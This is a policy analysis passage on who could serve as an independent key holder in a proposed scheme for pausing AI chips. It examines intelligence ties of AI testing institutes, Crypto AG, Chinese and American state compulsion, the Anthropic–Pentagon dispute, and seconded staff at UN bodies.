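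A key holder may also need intelligence to decide whether to refuse a signature. Satellite images and intercepted messages could be the only evidence that a state was building a secret data centre. UN weapons inspectors accepted intelligence from governments for similar reasons, though this made them somewhat less independent. A ban on all ties would also give organizations a reason to hide them, because it would exclude an institute that published its agreements with a security agency but not a front company that concealed them.

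These objections are good reasons to allow some contact, but they don't justify leaving intelligence services out of the clause. A workable rule would exclude any body that is an intelligence service, takes direction from one, or does intelligence work on behalf of one. Other bodies could receive warnings and security advice as long as they disclosed the arrangement. The 2024 proposal's wording about acting "on behalf of" a service would be useful because it covers contractors without covering everyone who has contact with the NSA.

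### The American AI testing institute

The institutes that test AI models for governments have open ties to intelligence services. An international key holder would probably rely on their results, or hire their staff, to judge when AI had become too dangerous.

The American institute is part of NIST, the civilian standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

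When the Commerce Department announced CAISI in 2025, it told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence community, among others. In May 2026 the centre moved beyond unclassified work by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

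By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. When the Commerce Department set up the task force in November 2024, its members included the Defense Department and the NSA.

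An executive order then gave the NSA a more powerful role than the civilian centre. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

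The Commerce Department, through NIST, must be consulted on the design of the process, but the NSA's director need not consult it about a particular model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the process. Later that month the NSA was discussing tests with developers, according to Bennet's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

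The order does not let the NSA block a release, and it rules out any mandatory licence, so the agency has less power than one of Buterin's key holders. But its role could make the results of the classified tests hard for other countries to accept. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that foreign developers may raise national security concerns at home by submitting models to an American signals intelligence agency. An international key holder that based its decisions on those tests would have the same difficulty, because its non-American members could not check them.

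The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These research centres take no money from AI developers, so they would be independent of the companies they assessed. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, so the proposed limit on military income would disqualify them as key holders.

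In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). A week later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials from the US AI testing agency would move to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, not to Clayton.

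On this evidence, the centre would still not count as a military body, because it is civilian in status, it makes no weapons, and no military can give it orders. But its ties to intelligence services are much closer than its formal position suggests, and a clause limited to military affiliation would miss them. Under the rule proposed above, the outcome would depend on whether the centre only shares its results with the NSA or runs tests on the NSA's behalf. The agreements for classified testing make that hard for an outsider to determine.

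### The British AI Security Institute

Britain's institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. The announcement said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and with the national security community, including GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

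The institute also has links through its staff. Adam Beaumont, who became its interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Some of its jobs require security clearance, which is unsurprising for work on whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

None of this gives GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence the power to direct the institute. Beaumont's career is the more important tie for a key-holding scheme, because a former intelligence officer may keep old loyalties or hope to return. A rule about institutions would not address that, so a charter would also need a rule about individuals.

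### Crypto AG

Ties can also be secret, as they were at Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. More than 120 countries bought the machines to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in equal shares for a total of about $5.75 million. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA owned the company until 2018, when it sold off the assets.

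The two agencies hid their purchase of Crypto AG behind a law firm in Liechtenstein, which set up shell companies and used bearer shares. Such shares belong to whoever holds the paper, so no register had to name the owners. At first only one member of the company's new board knew of the CIA's involvement, and most employees did not know whom they worked for. The German firm Siemens supplied business and technical advice.

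NSA experts helped weaken the machines' encryption in ways customers were unlikely to notice, which let the agencies read the messages. Switzerland's neutrality helped sell the machines, because a buyer that would never have trusted an American or German machine might trust a Swiss one.

People became suspicious of the company. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Bühler, who had not known who really owned the company, later voiced his doubts in public. Swiss federal police investigated but found no proof. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, which the company denied. Conclusive evidence appeared only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published details from the agencies' internal histories.

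The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation reported in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weakened machines. The Swiss service had used this knowledge to gather its own intelligence. Its successive heads did not properly inform the government, which learned the truth only in late 2019. The delegation considered the cooperation with the Americans lawful, but held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

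Part of the Swiss state knew the truth for 26 years and had a reason to keep quiet, so a host government's assurance is weak evidence that a key holder is independent.

Crypto AG also shows why the wording of an exclusion matters. Both owners were civilian, since the BND answers to the German chancellor's office. A clause that excluded only bodies controlled by military organizations would have treated Crypto AG as "non-military-affiliated" even if its ownership had been public. Naming intelligence services in the clause would have excluded the company once its owners were known, though it would not have revealed them.

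A key holder that an intelligence service secretly controlled could be harder to expose than Crypto AG. The company had to build a flaw into every rigged machine, and in the 1970s one of its engineers, Peter Frutiger, found weaknesses and fixed them for a customer. A compromised key holder could sign properly every week for years and obey the service only in the week when it should refuse, so until then an engineer would have no flaw to find. Buying a key holder might also cost little. The price of Crypto AG was roughly $50 million in today's money, a very small sum compared with the cost of a large data centre.

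### The Peace Corps rule

The US Peace Corps, which sends volunteers to work in other countries, has long excluded people with intelligence backgrounds, mainly out of concern that a host country might expel or harm volunteers it took for spies. The concern had some basis. In a recorded 1963 phone call, the agency's first director, Sargent Shriver, told President Kennedy he suspected that somebody was trying to place people in the Peace Corps despite the president's instructions.

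The Peace Corps rule applies to employees as well as volunteers and covers two kinds of background. The first is employment by an intelligence agency, meaning any US agency, or division of one, whose exclusive or principal function is intelligence. The second is intelligence activity for any employer, which includes the clandestine collection of information for use in US policy towards other countries, the analysis of that information, and training for such work. The rule treats civilian and military agencies alike, so the Peace Corps does not have to decide whether an agency is military, which is the question that makes Buterin's clause so hard to apply.

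Anyone who has worked for the CIA is permanently ineligible. People who have worked for other intelligence agencies, or done intelligence work elsewhere, must wait at least ten years. A relative's intelligence work can also disqualify an applicant, but the agency considers such cases individually. The CIA has also agreed not to hire former volunteers until five years after their service.

Applying the rule to a key holder's whole staff would exclude many qualified people. Many of those who know how to protect cryptographic keys learned to do so at the NSA, GCHQ or a similar agency. In Israel, the signals intelligence corps, Unit 8200, takes conscripts straight from school, and many of them later join security companies. A strict ten-year bar would keep out a typical conscript until about the age of 31. It would also have kept Beaumont out of a job like the one he took in 2025. Because employment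 alone is enough, the bar would also cover people who did no intelligence work, such as an agency's former cook.

The American wording would need changes for an international body. It covers only work for the US government, whereas a rule for key holders would have to cover work for any government. A permanent bar on one named agency would also start an argument over which other services should be treated the same way. A ten-year bar for all intelligence services would be simpler, and it matches the longest waiting period suggested above for former career officers.

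The full rule makes most sense for the few people who vote on signing or can physically reach the key. Others could disclose their background and work under supervision. For people whose relatives have intelligence ties, disclosure and a case-by-case decision would be fairer than a ban, since people cannot choose their parents' careers. However, having a spouse who currently works for an intelligence service would be a good reason to take somebody off the signing committee. The five-year restriction on later employment is also worth copying, because without it a service could reward a helpful committee member with a job.

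Excluding people with intelligence backgrounds cannot stop an intelligence service from approaching someone without one. In 2007 an official at the US embassy in Bolivia asked a group of Peace Corps volunteers to pass on the names of any Cubans and Venezuelans they met. The Peace Corps objected, and the embassy later admitted that the request had been improper. The request became known because people who heard it complained, so a key holder's charter should require staff to report such approaches and should protect staff who report them.

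## State direction of civilian bodies under military-civil fusion and emergency law

A key holder might make no weapons, take no military money and employ no military officers or spies, yet its government could still order it to sign. People raise this worry most often about China, where military-civil fusion is declared policy and the law obliges every organization to help the intelligence services. If that makes an organization military-affiliated, no Chinese organization could fill Buterin's non-military seat. But the American government can also compel private organizations, and in February 2026 it threatened to use one of its powers against Anthropic.

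### How military-civil fusion works

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned weapons companies to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015. Deng mostly wanted arms factories to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants the armed forces to draw on civilian technology and civilian firms to compete for military contracts that state companies used to win by default. *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* (Fritz) found that the term "military-civil fusion" spread through Chinese academic writing in much the same way as it did through the government's five-year plans.

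A Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping has led China's military-civil fusion policy since January 2017. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission. The fusion commission is a Party body, not a military or ordinary government one, and a status test would classify it as civilian even though its chair commands the armed forces.

Much of the daily work falls to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), a civilian ministry that regulates telephone networks and car makers and oversees the state tobacco monopoly. MIIT also oversees SASTIND, the agency that regulates the defence industry and licenses companies to develop and produce weapons. It runs the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities with close ties to the armed forces. One of them, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, researches weapons and "intelligent ammunition".

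Most of MIIT's officials have nothing to do with weapons, and no general can give them orders. But one of the ministry's universities designs ammunition, which is military work even under the narrow function test, so the ministry as a whole would fail that test, as Rosatom would. A drafter could therefore exclude MIIT without relying on any theory about military-civil fusion.

Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, although McFaul and colleagues see no change in the policy's aims. A charter that excluded "participants in military-civil fusion" would therefore depend on a label that the Chinese government could stop using.

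### The duty to assist intelligence work

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) contains the provisions that foreign governments cite most. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14, as Du and Yu (2020) summarize it, lets intelligence institutions require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant department, organization or citizen. Anyone who obstructs the work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

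The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* points out that the law does not name any particular service. However, Article 5 lists the kinds of institution the law covers, including military intelligence. Part of the Chinese armed forces can therefore call on a civilian organization directly, without going through a ministry.

This power less clearly covers a Chinese key holder's signature, because authorizing AI chips for another week is not obviously "intelligence work". Article 77 of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015, DigiChina translation) is broader. It requires citizens and organizations to give necessary support and assistance to the police, the state security services and "relevant military organs". The law defines national security widely enough to include the country's economic and social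 development, which a shutdown of its data centres would affect. A law on defence mobilization, in force since 2010, lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilization.

The Chinese government reads these laws much more narrowly. Officials point to Article 8 of the intelligence law, which requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China would never ask its companies to spy on other countries. The telecoms company Huawei obtained an opinion from a Chinese law firm that the law did not oblige it to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion focused on the wording of the statutes and ignored whether a company could in practice resist the party. His objection seems right for key holders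 too, because the statutes matter less than what would happen to an organization that invoked Article 8 and refused to cooperate.

China's foreign ministry says that military-civil fusion coordinates economic development with defence, and that other countries, including the United States, do the same. This is partly true, since the Pentagon buys AI from civilian companies and has commissioned technology executives as reserve officers. But the American government does not impose a general duty on organizations to assist its intelligence agencies.

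### How far fusion reaches in practice

The best public data on Chinese military purchases of AI come from McFaul and colleagues at CSET. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a portion by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including drones, translation systems, robots, simulators and logistics software.

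The notices listed 3,789 organizations as bidders, and 1,560 of them won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 (72%) were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

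State-owned companies took about 63% of the total recorded value of contracts won by the 338 organizations, and nontraditional vendors took about 26%. Where the notices gave a price, the average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The only nontraditional vendor to win 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company whose owners include executives of iFlytek, a firm that helped build the government's surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

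Civilian research bodies also supply the PLA. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the Seven Sons won 114. Some universities without well-documented defence links also sold the PLA products with clear military uses.

The figures have large gaps because they omit classified contracts and over a quarter of the notices gave no price. Whether a company counts as a nontraditional vendor depends on how it describes itself on its website, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these companies have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They also can't tell whether the fusion policy caused the pattern. A young software industry and a growing military budget might have produced it anyway.

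For the question of key holders, the most useful finding in these data is that companies competed for the contracts, even for fairly small sums. McFaul and colleagues explain that a public contract can lead to more profitable private ones, and that registered suppliers get subsidies and prestige. A follow-up, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, found the PLA's published requests strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wanted commercial vendors to answer them. The PLA would have little need to advertise if it could get whatever it wanted from any company by giving an order. The bidders are also a tiny share of China's tens of millions of companies, though the sample covers only AI contracts and so gives little indication of how many others serve the military in other ways.

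Some specialists think foreigners exaggerate the reach of military-civil fusion. In 2019 Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argued that any technology China could get that was useful to its military would end up in military hands. Responding to claims like this in Defense One (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai accepted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the armed forces. But they thought the Trump administration's hyperbole had created myths. Their example was its attempt to ban TikTok, which it justified partly by calling the company an active participant in fusion. They saw little evidence that TikTok had harmed national security.

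Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional commission that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's plan to catch up with and overtake the United States, particularly in fields like AI and robotics where America's lead is uncertain. That can be true without every hospital and botanical garden becoming an arm of the military, because a policy can help an army a great deal by recruiting a few thousand willing suppliers.

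The procurement data cover companies that wanted the work, so they can't show what would happen to an organization that did not want to do what the state asked. That is the case that matters for key holders, and no public dataset covers it.

### The argument that no Chinese body can qualify

The case for excluding every Chinese organization assumes that the Chinese state can command any organization on its territory, and that a state with this power can use it for its military. Every Chinese organization would then be military-affiliated, even a small medical charity that has never dealt with the military.

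The state can command any body in practice. The statutes have limits, but the Communist Party appoints or approves the heads of most large institutions and has ways to punish the others. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months. That dispute concerned finance rather than intelligence, but a key holder's directors would remember it when deciding whether to refuse a state order.

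Nearly every state could also use its command over civilian bodies for the military. In China, military intelligence can demand help directly, and Xi heads both the party and the armed forces. The American president is commander-in-chief, and in most states the people who can pass emergency laws also direct the army. If such a link made a body military-affiliated, only bodies in countries like Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, would be unaffiliated.

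The argument misuses the word "affiliated", which describes a relationship that some bodies have with a military and others do not. A tax office can demand money from every household, but households are not its affiliates. Likewise, a state's power over everybody does not show that a particular charity is affiliated with its military.

Someone who wants to exclude Chinese bodies could argue that the clause fails if the state can force a body to sign, whether or not that body counts as military-affiliated. This is a good argument, and it means that state coercion needs its own rule. But that rule would have to cover all states, including the US, since Buterin wants the scheme to bind everyone equally.

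The US rules on foreign investment define control as the power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised", so a power counts even before anyone has used it. In the Xiaomi case, however, the judge wanted evidence of effective control. The investment rule is the better model for key holders, because a holder could sign without incident for years and still be subject to state direction, just as it could if an intelligence service secretly controlled it.

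If every unused power counted as affiliation, though, the rule would again exclude everyone. The rule should therefore distinguish a power over a particular body from a power over the whole population. A defence ministry's right to dismiss a key holder's director should count as affiliation even if the ministry has never used it. A general emergency law should not, but whoever chooses the key holders should consider how easily the government could use it. That depends on whether a court could stop an order made under the law in time, whether the public would find out, and what would happen to a key holder that refused.

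### American powers of compulsion

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them before other orders. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and its managers can be imprisoned for up to a year. It is uncertain whether the Act covers signing with an authorization key. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject an order if the customer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if it doesn't provide the service ordered. A key holder might argue that it sells nothing. But the department can override these exceptions, and a government in an AI race would probably try to override them.

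The US government has tried to use a court order to make a company sign software. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789. Apple would also have had to sign the software, because iPhones run only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. Apple publicly refused. In a footnote to one of its briefs, the Justice Department hinted that it could demand the signing key instead. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

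In 2013, a court ordered Ladar Levison, the owner of the email provider Lavabit, to hand over the private encryption key that protected all of its users, because investigators wanted one user's data. Levison first supplied the key on paper in almost unreadable type. After the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he gave up the key and closed the company, but a court order barred him from explaining why.

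In 2007 Yahoo refused an order to help with surveillance of foreigners, and the US government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. A special court ruled against the company in secret in 2008, and the details became public only in 2014. An American key holder could likewise receive a secret order that its foreign co-signers might not learn about for years.

Courts sometimes stop the government, but rarely within a week. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal on 2 June, almost eight weeks later. If Truman had seized a signing key, he could have obtained eight signatures in that time. Weekly signing limits the damage, because a holder that won in court could refuse to sign from the following week. The government would avoid that limit by demanding the key itself, as it did from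 Lavabit.

### Anthropic's refusal

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the most recent case of an American organization refusing the U.S. military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models since 2024 under terms that restricted some uses. In autumn 2025 it asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

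On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that his two threats contradicted each other, because labeling the company a supply-chain risk would treat it as a danger to national security, while using the Defense Production Act would treat it as essential.

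Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. It never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the Act would have worked.

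Because the Pentagon had used two laws, the case split between two courts, and Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures before the end of the month. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to do the same on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during an active conflict. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could keep its other government customers while the cases went on.

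Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and neither side disputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Lin concluded that the government had really acted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon could still buy AI from another supplier. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

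On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted an argument of that kind in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the other label by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case has a wider definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that good intentions made no difference. The court accepted that Anthropic trains its values into each new version of the model, and thought the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions for ever. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

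Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". She thought the law was about deceit and subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Congress may also change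 the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence spending bill, pending in July, that would stop the Pentagon from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

The appeals ruling creates a problem for Buterin's scheme, which the judges had no reason to consider. Anthropic counted as a risk even though it could not turn off the Pentagon's models. A key holder would have that power over chips by design. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably refuse to buy any chip that needed an outsider's weekly signature, and could bar its contractors from using such chips in Pentagon work. The American military would then have the exemption the scheme is supposed to prevent, without anyone having to force a key holder to sign.

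The dispute is mixed evidence of an American body's ability to refuse the government. Anthropic kept its two restrictions. By 20 November it had held out for about 38 weeks, despite the president's public campaign against it, and one court had granted most of what it asked for. But a two-year pause would last almost three times as long. The company estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, which a smaller organization could not have survived. The government also punished Anthropic for refusing but did not send anyone to take what the company withheld.

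### Refusing in China and in the United States

The same questions give different answers in the two countries.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a general duty to assist? | Yes, for intelligence work and national security | No, but specific laws cover defence contracts, surveillance and help with court orders |
| Can a court stop the order? | Very unlikely | Yes, though perhaps only after weeks or months |
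| Would the public find out? | Probably not | Usually, but some orders are secret |
| Has anyone refused openly? | No well-known case involves a security agency | Apple in 2016 and Anthropic in 2026 |

China and the United States differ most in their courts. Chinese law bars citizens from suing over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and in 2017 Chief Justice Zhou Qiang publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. A Chinese key holder that received an order from military intelligence could not challenge it before an independent judge, and Article 7 would forbid it to tell its co-signers about the order. An American holder could challenge a similar order in court the same day and could also tell the press, unless a judge imposed secrecy.

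Chinese organizations may well resist state direction quietly, by delaying or pleading technical difficulties, and outsiders would not hear of it. The lack of known refusals is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. But quiet resistance is of little use to a key holder, because a missing signature is visible to the whole world within a week and would make the holder's defiance of the state public.

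American protections are also least reliable when a key holder would need them. The appeals court let the Pentagon's label stand in April partly because the country was in an active military conflict, and a race to build superintelligence would look at least as urgent to a judge. A president who believed a rival was about to win might also ignore a ruling, or take the key first and defend the decision afterwards. The American body is still better placed to refuse, but relying on it to do so for two years would be rash.

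Spreading the keys between rival countries would partly solve this problem, as long as the chips need every holder's signature. Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily compel an organization in the other's capital, so a holder in each would prevent either government from authorizing the chips alone. This would work even if the Chinese holder did whatever Beijing told it. It would not help if both governments wanted to keep the chips running, as one would expect of two states in a race.

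In that case the pause would depend on the remaining holder, and a purely domestic body in either country would be a poor choice for that role. A Chinese or American medical charity might have no military affiliation in the ordinary sense, but it would still be subject to a government with a strong reason to demand its signature. The charter should treat exposure to this government pressure as a separate ground for rejecting a candidate.

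## International bodies, their member states and their seconded staff

A single government can't give orders to an international body as easily as to a charity in its own capital. But states run most international bodies, and nearly all of those states have armies, so the widest reading of Buterin's clause would exclude the whole United Nations.

An international body can be non-military in four ways. Its founding document can limit its mandate to civilian work. Its staff can include nobody on the payroll of an army or defence ministry. Its funding can come from non-military sources, and it can be free to decide whether to sign without instructions from member states. A body can meet any of these conditions without the others. For example, the UN inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s had a disarmament mandate but also had many serving officers on their staff.

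### What Article 100 protects

Article 100 of the UN Charter, the best-known guarantee of freedom from instruction, forbids the Secretary-General and UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits every member state to respect the "exclusively international character" of their work and not to try to influence them.

The article protects officials, but not the councils of government delegates above them. Delegates to the Security Council vote as their governments instruct, and this is accepted practice. The Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and each has a veto. Any of them could use it to cause a pause if the Council had to approve each week's signature, or to block a pause if an official signed every week until the Council voted to stop.

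Article 100 would matter more if an official made the decision alone, but states would still choose the official and pay for the office. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, during his second term. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani blamed his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003 and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the job. The director of a body that holds an authorization key could similarly win a case against dismissal long after a successor had resumed signing.

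The guarantee is even weaker for seconded staff, whom a government lends to an international body, often while still paying their salaries. A seconded officer normally returns to the army afterwards and depends on it for the next promotion.

### Lent officers at peacekeeping headquarters

UN peacekeeping grew quickly to more than 70,000 troops in the early 1990s, and its New York headquarters lacked the budget to manage it. The General Assembly encouraged the Secretary-General to ask governments for free staff. The UN called them "gratis personnel" and divided them into two types, according to a United Nations (1997) press release. Type I were mostly interns and technical experts, who caused little concern. Type II included military officers and people working in peacekeeping, humanitarian aid, the war crimes tribunals and administration.

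The UN had 442 type II staff on 31 October 1996, according to the *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997) of the General Assembly's budget committee. The peacekeeping department had 141 of them, mainly military officers, and the weapons inspectorate for Iraq had 112. Pakistan's delegate said that 125 of the peacekeeping department's 143 military staff were on loan. Because the loaned staff remained employees of their own governments, Article 100 did not apply to them and they were not accountable to the Secretary-General.

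Part of the dispute was about who got the posts. Keeping an officer in New York is expensive, so rich countries supplied most of them. Tanzania, speaking for the developing countries, complained that they filled only 32 of the department's 125 lent posts although they had contributed thousands of peacekeeping troops. Cuba made the more serious accusation that some states used lent staff to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain sensitive information. As evidence, it cited some governments' replies that they would rather lend people when the UN invited them to propose candidates for ordinary vacancies. But a government may also prefer lending simply because its army doesn't want to lose a good officer to another employer.

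The United States replied that peacekeeping needed expertise that only serving officers had, and that ordinary recruitment would have been too slow. But it admitted that some international civil servants reported to staff on loan who were not bound by the UN's rules, and it agreed that this should change.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) without a vote on 15 September 1997. It told the Secretary-General to phase out type II staff, except for very specialized work and urgent, temporary help with new missions, and applied Article 100 to anyone who stayed under those exceptions. The United Nations (1998) reports that in April 1998 the head of peacekeeping announced a plan to end the loans of staff to his department by the end of the year and open 106 posts to recruitment, while the United States warned against moving too fast.

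A United Nations budget record from 1998 shows that about 36 of the department's 106 posts would still need people in active military or police service, though the UN would now employ them. Employment by the UN may be enough for someone who plans troop movements, but an officer on a UN contract still has a military career to return to. A key holder's ban on voting by serving officers should therefore cover officers on such contracts too.

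### How US intelligence used the inspections in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, recalled in an oral history interview that he chose staff above all for their weapons expertise (Krasno and Ekeus). Most people with that expertise work for governments, and sixteen states lent UNSCOM military officers and other staff. During the 1997 debate, the European Union opposed a limit on lent staff in any one unit and named UNSCOM as a body that should be free to keep relying on outside support.

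US intelligence used UNSCOM in at least two ways. The better documented operation began with UNSCOM's consent. The Iraqi security forces that hid weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and they used the same coded radio frequencies for both. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, asked Israeli intelligence in 1995 for commercial radio scanners that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. The inspectors recorded Iraqi radio traffic, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted it.

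In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the scanners with automatic receivers that relayed the signals by satellite to the NSA. The Americans let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The NSA supplied partial transcripts, whereas the Israelis had supplied complete ones, and the inspectors, who had at first collected the intelligence themselves, could no longer tell what they were missing. UNSCOM officials at one point became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

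The other operation involved UNSCOM's cameras. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from remote Iraqi sites to UNSCOM's office in Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a March 1999 Washington Post report that the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to the Post, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages were unrelated to its search for weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that the Post identified the technicians as intelligence operatives and said that at least two others who ran the cameras were CIA employees.

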